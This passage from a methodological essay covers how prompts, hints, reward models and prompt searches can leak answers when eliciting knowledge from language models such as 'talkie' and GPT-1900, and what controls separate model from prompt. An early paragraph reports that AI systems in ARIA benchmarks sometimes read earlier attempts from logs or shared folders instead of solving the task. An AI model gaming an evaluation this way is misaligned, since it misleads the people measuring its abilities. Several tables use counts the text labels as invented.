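An experimenter who rewrites a prompt a dozen times, keeping each change that brings the answer nearer to classes and parts, puts her own knowledge of the rule into the final wording. Automated searches for prompts have had a similar problem. Researchers had searched for the prompts that gave the highest scores when models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, were tested on facts such as where a person was born. They took the gains as evidence that the models contained more knowledge. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the better prompts partly just fitted the answers common in the test set. Worked examples helped mainly by showing what type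 of answer was wanted, such as a city. Extra passages helped mostly when they contained the answer or allowed the model to reconstruct it.

A reader who picks the best of many outputs also supplies the answer, but after the model has written them, because the reader uses their own knowledge to tell the best sentence from the rest.

ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has two benchmarks for AI systems that try to discover the rules of simulated worlds. On one, it runs each model three times in each world and keeps the best run. On the other, it runs 50 attempts and looks at how much they vary and how they fail. The second method is better for elicitation because it shows whether a good answer is typical. ARIA also noticed a leak unrelated to wording. When old logs or shared folders were visible, the systems sometimes tried to read earlier attempts instead of working out the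 rules. A base model can't open folders, but earlier attempts would be similarly available to it unless each level of hints started from a fresh prompt.

### The GPT-1900 physics study

In March 2026 Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, published an attempt to lead a historical model to quantum theory and relativity. Most of the routes described so far are relevant to his attempt.

Hla, who publishes his models and data as mhla, trained the base version of GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens from digitised books, including the British Library's, and old American newspapers. He describes a filter for removing post-1900 physics on the corpus's page. It rejects a document if it contains a word such as "photon" or "spacetime", refers five or more times to years after 1900, or contains three or more ambiguous terms such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". A 1903 article that referred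 four times to years after 1900 and used "quantum" once would pass.

Hla then trained the model further on physics texts, taught it to answer questions, and used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more probable. A modern model judged the answers. On the page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he says that the model receives evidence such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies or radioactive decay, and has to work out why the physics of its time cannot explain it.

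Hla's test prompts list observations and classical assumptions, and the model must say which assumption is wrong. An invented example might include the observation that dim violet light frees electrons from a metal while bright red light does not, followed by the assumptions that light is a continuous wave, that energy is conserved, and that electrons carry charge. Such a prompt gives the model selected evidence, a list of assumptions to choose from, and the premise that one of them is wrong. Hla cautions that he framed the tests with modern knowledge.

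The model mostly failed. 张 reports that it could produce plausible physical language but usually imitated old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. Its answers were occasionally striking. When presented with the photoelectric effect, it once proposed that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in quanta.

How much of that answer came from the model? If the prompt lists the continuity of light among the assumptions, a model only has to pick that one and deny it to get most of the way. Three changes to a prompt of this kind would help to find out, though none of them deals with everything:

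| Change to the prompt | What continued success would count against | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reword every sentence | Dependence on one lucky phrase | The menu and the presupposition, which survive rewording |
| Add irrelevant assumptions | A lucky pick from a short list | Easy elimination of the irrelevant ones |
| Remove the assumptions | Choice from a menu | The selected observations, and the hint that something is wrong |

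Removing the assumptions is the most informative of the three, because the model then has to name the faulty idea itself.

Another objection is that the model could have drawn its answer from older physics. Newton thought that light consists of particles, and any large collection of nineteenth-century science will mention his theory, if only to reject it. A closer precursor is George Stokes's 1897 explanation of X-rays, discovered two years earlier, as a great many independent pulses in the ether. A model that applied this idea to ordinary light would produce almost exactly the answer that GPT-1900 gave. Neither Newton nor Stokes held that the energy of each unit depends on the light's frequency, so an answer that included this relation would be much more impressive. The model might still have worked it out from the prompt's observations about red and violet light, which point toward it,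 but doing so would require real inference.

The answer may also come from later text in the training data. The physics models build on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, whose training included physics texts from as late as 1904. Max Planck had introduced fixed amounts of energy in December 1900. Hla, writing as mhla, notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model also includes some data from after 1900. He built a separate series of models without that data, and only their answers avoid this objection.

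The reward is harder to excuse because, as with talkie's tuning, a modern judge that favoured answers nearer the truth would have moved GPT-1900 toward quantum theory even if the text had been clean. Hla also chose among versions by their results. He saved version 6 at step 385 of its training because its evaluation score peaked there, at 0.58, and he describes version 11 as the best performer. This is a normal way to build a model, but a peak score overstates what the old text had taught it, and so does a single good answer among many poor ones.

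The answer about pulses is therefore only a sign that the model could sometimes combine old ideas with the evidence in front of it. Anything it wrote about gravity is even weaker evidence because, according to 张, Hla gave the model the elevator thought experiment, in which a person inside can't tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly deduce general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks the difficulty is in arriving at those assumptions. The elevator thought experiment supplies a large part of what he considers difficult.

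The failures are the most reliable results, because nearly every leak should have made success easier. This small model could not do the task even with generous help, but a larger one trained on the same kind of text might succeed.

### Supplying evidence only when the model asks

The Einstein Test, which five researchers proposed in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026, includes a safeguard against giving away the answer through the choice of evidence. An expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. The testers then tell the AI system which problem scientists of the time faced, taking care not to emphasise facts that seem important only in hindsight.

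After that, a team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system requests the result of an experiment, the team supplies it if people of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment was beyond the techniques of the time, the team replies that it isn't feasible. The system may then design another approach, which the team must have carried out. The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up.

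This lets the model, rather than the tester, choose the evidence. A model that asks how the energy of the freed electrons changes with the colour of the light has identified a relevant measurement, which GPT-1900 did not have to do. The remedy is incomplete, as its proposers partly recognise. The opening description of the problem can still hint at the answer, and someone still has to choose which breakthrough to test. The replies can also give information away. If the team has a precise table ready for one request and only a vague remark for another, the model can tell which of its questions were good ones.

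The procedure also needs a system that can make requests, which a base model can't do reliably. A simplified version might work for "ever". The model writes a sentence containing the word, and the helper answers only "right" or "wrong". Twenty answers carry at most twenty bits, and the model's own sentences determine what the answers are about.

For elicitation, a calculation should replace the human helper. If an English speaker supplies the verdicts, the model could learn the rule from them without having known it before. The experimenter can instead calculate each verdict from the model's own probabilities, using the corrected score for minimal pairs, and return "right" or "wrong". Both the sentences and the judgments then come from what the model learned in training. The experimenter has to set the threshold for "right" beforehand, because otherwise she could adjust it until the verdicts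 agreed with the rule.

### Whether a leading question can elicit anything

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first suggests doubling the side, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then a side of three feet, which gives nine. He sees that both answers are wrong. Socrates then draws the diagonals and, through questions, gets the boy to agree that the square built on the diagonal has an area of eight. Socrates claims that he has taught the boy nothing and that the boy has recollected what he already knew.

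Socrates supplied the solution by drawing the diagonal. He did elicit some judgments from the boy, who could count the half-squares and tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Leading questions to a language model divide in the same way. "Is it not true that *ever* may stand wherever what we say of a class holds of its parts?" might elicit agreement, and that agreement might rest on what the model has learned about "ever". But the question can't elicit the rule, because it already states the rule. Agreement is also poor evidence. Talkie's training data presumably includes translations of Plato, in which the person answering Socrates agrees with nearly everything, so a base model will tend to agree with a false rule too. Before counting agreement as evidence, the experimenter would at least have to suggest some false rules with equal confidence.

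A question can also lead by directing attention. "What changes when we put *ever* after *one man* instead of *every man*?" directs the model to a specific contrast, but the model has to supply the difference and the reason for it. The answer can count as elicitation if it depends on the model's prior knowledge of *ever*, and the experimenter should then describe the result as elicitation with that hint.

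Socrates said that the boy's opinions were like a dream, not yet knowledge, and that the boy would come to know the matter if people asked him about it many times and in many ways. The equivalent test for "ever" would be whether the model, after stating the rule, can apply it to an expression that wasn't in any of the questions, such as "at most four of the".

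## Control experiments that separate the model's contribution from the prompt's

In the invented results for the graded hints, talkie-1930 stated the rule 14 times in 100 after seeing one pair of sentences, and 61 times in 100 when the prompt also mentioned classes and their parts. Both counts depend on what talkie learned in training and on what the prompt revealed. A control experiment separates the two influences by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The experimenter can give the same prompt to a reader who never learned where "ever" goes, or give talkie a prompt of the same form about a rule it can't have learned.

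### Random labels and untrained models

Researchers have developed controls of this kind for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. If a probe is right 97% of the time, the model may have encoded parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probe to predict the random tags. The language model can't have encoded tags that the researchers had only just made up, so they attributed success on this task to the probe's ability to memorise. They called the difference between the two accuracies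 selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, their simplest probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

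Prompts need the same scrutiny, as Cao and colleagues found for the automated searches run on BERT. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how far such searches can mislead, using LAMA, which tests facts with incomplete sentences such as "Dante was born in ...". BERT got 31.1% right with prompts written by people and 42.2% with prompts found by an automated search called AutoPrompt. Their method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt's words, reached 48.6%.

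Zhong and colleagues tested how much the searches contributed by running them on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which contains no learned facts. With OptiPrompt, this copy still answered 19.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same facts, because the search had fitted the prompt to common answers. For example, "Antarctica" is correct for 72% of the continent questions, so a prompt that always produces it scores well even if the model has no knowledge of geography.

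A control reader can fail because it is incapable, even when the prompt supplies the answer. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random copy because that copy was too hard to steer with a prompt. AutoPrompt was still exploiting the same regularities: with the trained BERT, it had found prompts for six types of fact that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues then labeled each test question easy if any of three simple models could predict its answer from the data used to tune the prompts, and hard otherwise.

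| Prompts | All 34,039 facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt beats the human prompts by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Some of its gain probably came from BERT's knowledge, though Zhong and colleagues caution that a "hard" fact may still be predictable in some way their three models missed.

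### The same prompt for a control reader

A control reader is a model or person who receives the same prompt but lacks the implicit knowledge under test. The experimenter keeps the sampling settings and answer length the same, and has one grader score all the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the control reader states the rule as often as talkie does, the prompt alone was enough to produce it. Talkie may still have used its own knowledge, but the experiment gives no evidence that it did.

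Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* to test methods that describe a model's internal state in words. In these methods, a second model, the verbalizer, receives the first model's internal state and answers questions about it. For the control, they had the verbalizer answer from the original text alone. On six kinds of question, a Llama model given only text averaged 64%, the same as the better of two methods that used internal states and well above the other's 38%. The test therefore could not show that either method had learned anything from the first model.

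They then trained the first model on made-up facts about made-up people. Both methods scored zero on these people. When only the verbalizer had learned about a set of made-up people, it still answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, even though the model it was supposed to be describing knew nothing about them. A grader who knows the rule for "ever" could make the same mistake by reading the rule into a vague sentence from talkie.

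A control reader for "ever" is hard to find, because any model that reads English well has learned where the word goes. A modern chatbot told to forget the rule is no use, given the finding about instructed cutoffs that Yakura and colleagues cite, and an untrained model can't write a sentence. An experimenter could recruit people who know no English and give them a translation of the prompt in which "ever" appears as an unknown word. Their language may have a similar word that could help them, so the experimenter should choose the language with care.

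### How many bits the prompt supplies

Comparing readers gives a way to measure how much a prompt reveals. Let R be the control reader, C the set of statements that the experimenter will accept, P the prompt under test, and P₀ a neutral prompt in the same format that gives no information about where "ever" goes. The prompt supplies

log₂ p_R(C | P) − log₂ p_R(C | P₀)

bits, where p_R(C | P) is the probability that the control reader gives an acceptable statement after reading P. Each bit doubles the control reader's chance of success.

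Suppose the control reader succeeds once in 1,024 attempts with the neutral prompt. Raising that chance to certainty would take 10 bits, because 1/1,024 is 2⁻¹⁰. If the hints raise the control reader's chance to 1/4, or 2⁻², they supply 8 of the 10 bits. If talkie reaches 1/2 with the same hints, it adds 1 more bit, leaving it 1 bit short of certainty.

The same calculation measures the advantage of a weak hint. Suppose that at level 4 talkie gets 14 answers in 100 right and the control reader gets 1, and that at level 7 talkie gets 95 and the control reader gets 94. These numbers are invented, like all the counts for talkie in this section. Talkie then adds log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, at level 4 and about 0.02 bits at level 7. A large lead for talkie at level 7 would suggest that it simply writes better than the control reader.

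Bits measure ratios, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. For this reason, the experimenter should also report the raw counts. Talkie's contribution also depends on the prompt. With the neutral prompt, it might succeed once in 256 attempts, which is 2 bits better than the control reader. With the hints, it might add only 1 bit, because the hints repeat part of what it learned in training.

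The experimenter has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, because an acceptable statement can take countless forms. If talkie gets 50 of 100 answers right and the other reader gets 25, the estimate of talkie's contribution is 1 bit, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.6. Four hundred answers from each would halve that uncertainty. Small probabilities need far more answers. A reader with a true success rate of 1/1,024 will get nothing right in 100 attempts about 91% of the time, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The experimenter can report a bound instead. No successes in 1,000 attempts puts the rate below about 0.3%, so a prompt that raises it to 25% has supplied at least 6.4 bits.

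The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- The experimenter fixed C beforehand and applied the same standard to both readers.
- The samples are independent.
- The neutral prompt really is neutral.
- The control reader matches talkie in everything except knowledge of "ever".

The last assumption is the least likely to hold.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a related measure for fine-tuning. They add up how surprising the model finds each training label just before learning from it, then subtract what the same number of fresh labels would cost the finished model:

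EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the surprisal of the label yᵢ for the input xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ are the model's parameters before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average surprisal on new labels. If four labels have surprisals of 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model averages 1 bit on new labels, the excess description length is 10 − 4 × 1 = 6 bits. Random labels give a value near zero, because learning them does not help the model predict new ones.

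Work with this measure supports the idea that elicitation takes little information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance if the model already has the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap. But Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, so a short prompt can teach a lot. Even if one pair of sentences is enough for talkie, then, talkie may not have already known the rule, and the experimenter still has to measure how much the prompt teaches the control reader.

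### When the control reader can work out the rule

A control is hardest to interpret when its readers are clever enough to infer the rule from the examples. Suppose 100 people who know no English read a translation of the level 5 prompt, with its ten pairs of sentences, and 30 of them find the rule. Talkie's 37 in 100 would look unimpressive by comparison, but talkie may be much worse than these people at inferring rules from examples. If so, it could not have reached 37 without having already learned something about "ever".

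The invented-rule control measures how well talkie can infer a rule from ten pairs when it has no relevant knowledge. The experimenter keeps the format and replaces "ever" with a coined word that follows a rule absent from English. For example, "wesk" might fit only where the two people or things named could change places without making the sentence false:

> RIGHT: Ann wesk met Tom. WRONG: Ann wesk paid Tom. RIGHT: The mill wesk stood near the church. WRONG: The mill wesk stood behind the church. The rule which divides the right from the wrong is that

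Finding this rule, like finding the one for "ever", requires noticing that one sentence guarantees another. For example, if Ann met Tom, then Tom met Ann. Reversing the "ever" rule would be an easier way to invent a rule, but a bad one, because talkie may have learned a similar pattern from English words such as "somewhat", which tend to avoid negatives. Before using "wesk", the experimenter should check that talkie's probabilities favor neither the right sentences nor the wrong ones.

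A companion control keeps the original sentences and the true rule but replaces "ever" with "wesk" throughout. The table gives invented results for all three prompts.

| Prompt with ten pairs | Talkie, correct in 100 | People who know no English, correct in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever", true rule | 37 | 30 |
| "Wesk", true rule | 12 | 29 |
| "Wesk", average of ten invented rules | 6 | 28 |

The people do about equally well with all three prompts, as expected if they are solving a puzzle each time. Talkie does six times better with "ever" than with the invented rules, a difference of about 2.6 bits that inference from ten pairs does not explain. So the experiment is still evidence for elicitation, even though the control reader did nearly as well as talkie on the original prompt.

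Between the first and middle rows, talkie's score drops from 37 to 12 although the rule and sentences are the same, so harder invented rules can't be the whole explanation for the lower scores. If anything, the 12 is too high, since talkie may identify the coined word in "No man wesk bought it" as "ever". The word's strangeness might also lower the score. The experimenter can test that by replacing "since" with "wesk" in the practice rule about "since" and "for". If talkie can no longer explain that rule either, the strangeness is part of the reason for the low score.

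An invented rule must also pose the same kind of problem as the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's random tags for failing to do this. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task each word always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise a list. For the same reason, "wesk" should appear with a wide range of verbs and prepositions, and an answer that only lists them should not count.

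A good score on the invented rules is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to make a pretrained model predict parts of speech, then ran a control with random tags. The model scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, prompting would have been the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other results suggested that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. If talkie does well with "wesk", the prompt has made inference too easy, and the remedy is to use fewer pairs, because the result doesn't show whether talkie already knew the rule for "ever".

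Ten invented rules are better than one because a single rule may happen to be easy. The spread of their scores matters as well as the average. If all ten rules score between 2 and 11, a score of 37 is well outside their range. If one scores 50 and the others about 1, the average is still about 6, but a score of 37 could easily be due to chance differences between rules. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with two kinds of randomised control and scales each comparison by that control's spread, because the two controls differed more in spread than in average.

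### False rules, missing hints and new wordings

The false-rule control tests whether the model will follow any hint it receives, even a wrong one. The experimenter writes a second prompt that points just as strongly to a false rule. If the original says "The reader should consider what a statement about a whole class implies for its parts", the false version could say "The reader should consider whether the sentence speaks of one occasion or of many". Neither prompt should include example sentences, because the examples would contradict the false rule.

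We can use the control reader to check that the two hints are equally strong. The false hint should make the false rule more likely by about as many bits as the true hint adds to the true rule. If talkie then states the true rule 50 times in 100 after the true hint, and the false rule 48 times in 100 after the false hint, it is probably just following hints. If it states the false rule only 9 times, something in its training is working against that rule.

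Some answers will fit neither rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asks models about invented star systems described in the prompt, sometimes with a wrong figure in the question, and distinguishes models that correct the error from those that agree with it and those that do neither. The same three categories would work here. The strongest result would be for talkie to state the true rule despite the false hint. But agreeing with the hint would not prove that talkie hadn't learned the true rule. Many old grammars were wrong, so talkie might agree with a mistaken author even if it had learned the correct pattern.

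Removing hints one at a time can understate how much each one matters, because another hint may produce many of the same correct answers. Suppose the full level 6 prompt yields 61 correct answers, 55 without the pairs of sentences, 37 without the sentence about classes and parts, and 2 without either. The pairs look almost useless when only they are removed, but adding them to the prompt that lacks both hints raises the count from 2 to 37. Four hints have only 16 possible combinations, so it is feasible to test them all.

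Removing the evidence from a prompt can also show that the model didn't need it. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examines a life-science benchmark in which models predict how far drug programmes advanced. Without the dossier of evidence, 84.9% of the predictions for 238 cases were still right. When the question asked for the recorded outcome instead of a prediction, 93.7% of the answers were the same, so the models could have been recalling outcomes rather than predicting them. Similarly, talkie might explain the rule for "ever" equally well with no hints, which would be a reason to search the training text again for a precursor.

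Paraphrases test whether success depends on the exact wording. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with the prompt "has the position of" and 50.9% of the time with "has the position of a". "Bishop" was the correct answer in only 27.3% of cases.

The number of wordings that must work depends on the claim. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in any one context, but as known only if the model can answer regardless of how the question is phrased. An experimenter needs only one reliable wording, preferably confirmed with fresh samples, to claim that the rule can be elicited, but needs most wordings to work to claim that talkie can explain the rule in general. Failure with one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks the rule, because *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found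 that models hold more facts than the single best template elicits. But paraphrasing doesn't remove a hint that all the wordings share, such as the one about classes and parts.

### A model trained without the relevant sentences

The most direct control is to train talkie again without the sentences that taught it where "ever" goes. If the new model states the rule just as often in response to the same prompt, the original model did not need those sentences to state it. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* studied words like "ever" in models trained on filtered text, but it tested what the models had learned and did not ask them to explain it.

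Deleting every sentence with "ever" from the training text would leave a model that doesn't know the word. A more precise filter would delete only sentences like "Every man who ever bought it died in it", but models can often infer the missing usage from other sentences. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, in which the learner sees the construction itself, from indirect evidence, which requires an inference from other sentences. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, models trained without any direct examples of a construction still did nearly as well on it. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence had no consistent effect. Performance on some constructions improved, perhaps because the removed sentences were unusually complex.

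A better method might be to keep the sentences and move "ever" to a random place in each one. This would keep the word common but remove the pattern in where it appears. The experimenter would have to do the same with "any", "anyone", "anything" and similar words. Another model should train on the same text with an unrelated adverb moved instead, so that both models train on equally damaged English.

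The new model must then fail the minimal pairs. If it still prefers "Every man who ever bought it" in 85 of 100 pairs, it has learned the pattern from something else and can't serve as a control. If it fails the pairs but states the rule as often as before, the statement must come from the prompt or from something else in the old text, such as a grammar book. That outcome would fit Pasternak's suggestion that a model's explicit knowledge of language may be like knowing a bread recipe, separate from the knowledge it uses to write.

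Most experimenters cannot afford to train a model of talkie's size, and small models like those Güven and colleagues trained probably could not write an explanation. Two medium-sized models might work, as long as the unaltered one can state the rule when given some level of hint.

### Talkie's modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing as talkie, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. They offer it for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, their account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The modern model is useful as a positive control, a case where the method ought to work. It can't serve as a control reader for "ever", because it handles English as well as talkie does and its training data probably includes a linguist's explanation of the word.

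The experimenter should first confirm that the twin's training data included an explanation of the rule, for instance with the completion test used to look for leaks in talkie, and then give the twin the same prompts as talkie. If the twin states the rule at level 1, the prompts can draw out an explanation that was in the training data of a model this size. If it fails even at level 6, either the prompts are poor or models of this size can't express the rule, and talkie's failure on the same prompts would mean little.

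Levine and colleagues report that talkie does about as well as the twin on core language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge, and that dropping questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the average gap. The twin therefore has some advantages besides having read modern linguistics. But prompts in the style of an old grammar put the twin at a disadvantage, so it should also get a version of those prompts in modern English.

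If the two models do equally well, the scoring may be too generous. A similar problem appeared in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, where one system's questions counted as successes 92–98% of the time at every cutoff from 2010 to 2024, before and after the end of its model's training data. The questions were so broad that later research nearly always touched on them. An answer such as "*ever* stands where the sense admits it" is similarly broad, and would count as a success whether talkie or the twin gave it.

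### The cost of searching for a prompt

All these comparisons assume that the experimenter did not choose the prompt because it worked. Suppose each prompt has a 2% chance of producing an acceptable statement by luck. With 50 independent prompts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. An experimenter who tries all 50 and publishes only a successful one therefore has a good chance of reporting a result that is due to luck.

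Choosing the best of N prompts with knowledge of the answer adds at most log₂ N bits, because the chance that at least one prompt succeeds is at most N times the average chance for one prompt. For 50 prompts the limit is 5.6 bits. In the example, the search multiplied the chance of success by about 32, which is 5 bits. A search through 1,024 prompts could supply all 10 bits in the earlier calculation, even if no reader could find a hint in any of the prompts.

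An experimenter who has already searched through N prompt variants can subtract log₂ N from talkie's contribution, but this correction is harsh, and N has to include any variants that were tried and forgotten. Giving the control reader its own prompt search is fairer. Zhong and colleagues did this when they ran the full search on the random copy of BERT, instead of testing it only with the prompts that had worked on the trained one.

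It is better still to keep the search away from the concept under test by developing the format on practice rules. In a stricter version, a second person chooses several other unwritten rules and keeps them sealed until the experimenter has fixed the format and settings. The second person waits until then to write the hints for each rule, and the experimenter reports every result. The choice of format then can't contain information about the sealed answers. The hints can still leak the answers in any of the ways that prompts do, so each sealed rule needs its own control reader and invented rules.

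### Reading the results together

A test can reject bad explanations without confirming a good one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics, where a common test of a simplified model is whether it can predict its own future. A model that represents every state of a system as zero passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because zero is always followed by zero. The study also tried a check on features inside language models, which correctly rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless ones. But when the researchers removed the features that had passed most strongly, only 45% of them had the expected effect on the language model's predictions, compared with 0.5% of the comparison features.

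For "ever", elicitation is more likely, but not certain, if control readers fail and scores on invented rules are poor. Talkie could, for instance, be recalling the rule from an old grammar that the control reader could not have read. The table therefore assumes that a search of the training text found no statement of the rule, and that the experimenter fixed the prompts in advance.

| Result | Most likely reading | What remains uncertain |
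|---|---|---|
| Talkie states the rule. The control reader fails, and talkie fails on the invented rules. | Elicitation | The search may have missed a precursor, or the control reader may be too weak. |
| Talkie and the control reader both succeed, but talkie fails on the invented rules. | The control reader inferred the rule, and talkie probably drew on its training. | The invented rules may be harder than the true one. |
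| Both succeed, and talkie also succeeds on the invented rules. | Inference from the prompt is enough to explain the answer. | Talkie may know the rule as well, so a weaker hint is worth trying. |
| Talkie states true and false rules equally often, as the hints suggest. | Talkie is following the hints. | It may know the rule and still imitate a mistaken author. |
| Talkie succeeds with one wording and fails with its paraphrases. | Luck, or a clue in that wording | Fresh samples may show that the one wording works reliably. |
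| A model trained without the pattern fails the minimal pairs but states the rule as often as talkie. | The statement comes from the prompt or from other old text. | The original talkie may have reached it by a different route. |
| Talkie fails and the modern twin succeeds. | The prompts can draw out a rule that a model has read. | Talkie may lack the rule, or need a stronger hint to state it. |
| Talkie and the twin both fail. | The prompts are poor, or models of this size can't state the rule. | Whether talkie could state the rule with better prompts |

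## Judging whether the explanation is right and is the model's own

All these comparisons depend on counting correct answers, so someone has to judge whether each stated rule is true of English and, separately, whether it describes how the model uses "ever".

The school version is right about negatives and questions but leaves out good sentences such as "Every man who ever bought it died in it". If the model also prefers that sentence, the school version describes the model too narrowly.

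A general statement can be true of English without describing the model. Suppose talkie writes that "ever" can be used wherever a statement about a class also holds for its parts, but its probabilities follow a cruder pattern, in which "ever" is likely anywhere after "no" or "every". "*Ever* follows *no* and *every*" would then describe the model accurately, though it would be a poor rule of English. Talkie probably didn't reach the statement it wrote by generalising from its own use of the word. The statement more likely came from a hint or from an old book that the search missed.

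### The test on new sentences

The best way to answer both questions is to give the explanation to someone who doesn't know the rule and see what that person can do with it:

1. The experimenter writes new sentences containing "ever", half of them good English, and has English speakers confirm which half.
2. A program works out the model's own verdict on each sentence. It counts a sentence as accepted if adding "ever" costs fewer bits than a threshold fixed beforehand.
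3. The reader sorts the sentences into good and bad without any explanation.
4. The reader receives the model's explanation, word for word, and sorts them again.
5. The experimenter compares the second sorting with English usage, and separately with the model's verdicts.

Research on whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour often uses the same two rounds. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure, in which the predictor has the same information both times except for the explanation, so any improvement should come from that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

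gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the reader now gets everything right, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative gain means the explanation misled the reader.

Like the control readers, these readers should know no English and work from a translation. English speakers would sort the sentences by what sounds right and score well even with a useless explanation. Anyone who gets well over half the sentences right in the first round has help from somewhere else. The translator shouldn't know the rule either, because a translator who knows it could easily turn a muddled explanation into a clear one without noticing.

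A language model could replace the human readers at lower cost, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work that did this in similar tests. But the model would already place "ever" correctly without the explanation, and results can depend on which model is used. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models tried to predict another model's behaviour from its explanations. After researchers trained that model to explain itself, its explanations improved the weaker models' predictions but worsened the stronger models' predictions, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

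### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The experimenter has written 60 new sentences, ten of each of six kinds. Each of the last three columns shows how a reader would sort them after receiving a different explanation.

| Kind of sentence | English | Model accepts, of 10 | School version | General version | "After *no* or *every*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No man ever bought it. | good | 10 | good | good | good |
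| One man ever bought it. | bad | 0 | bad | bad | bad |
| Every man who ever bought it died in it. | good | 9 | bad | good | good |
| Every man who bought it ever died in it. | bad | 8 | bad | bad | good |
| At most four of the men ever bought it. | good | 2 | bad | good | bad |
| At least four of the men ever bought it. | bad | 1 | bad | bad | bad |

A careful reader who makes no slips would then get these scores out of 60:

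| Explanation | Agreement with English | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 30 | 30 |
| School version | 40 | 40 |
| General version | 60 | 42 |
| "After *no* or *every*" | 40 | 54 |

The general version fits English perfectly, but its gain in predicting the model is only (42 − 30) / 30, or 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the crude rule. If this model stated the general version, the experimenter should accept the rule as true but doubt that it came from the model's use of "ever". If the model stated the crude rule, it would have missed the target concept but described its own use of "ever" fairly well.

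The experimenter should look at each kind of sentence as well as the totals. The general version and the model differ on 16 of the 20 sentences in the fourth and fifth rows, but on only two of the other 40. This model would pass a minimal-pair test that compared only "every man who" with "one man who", so the test on new sentences has to include kinds of sentence that the pairs left out.

Readers make mistakes, so some of them should receive a linguist's statement of the rule instead of the model's. If they sort only 50 out of 60 sentences correctly, 50 is the practical ceiling. The experimenter should also remove any test sentence that resembles an example in the model's explanation, since a reader could sort it by matching it to the example.

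### Whether the explanation is the model's own

An explanation can agree with the model without coming from the model's own knowledge, because someone else's explanation might agree just as well. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 modern models. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained each answer. Five other models then predicted the 18 models' answers to similar cases. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%.

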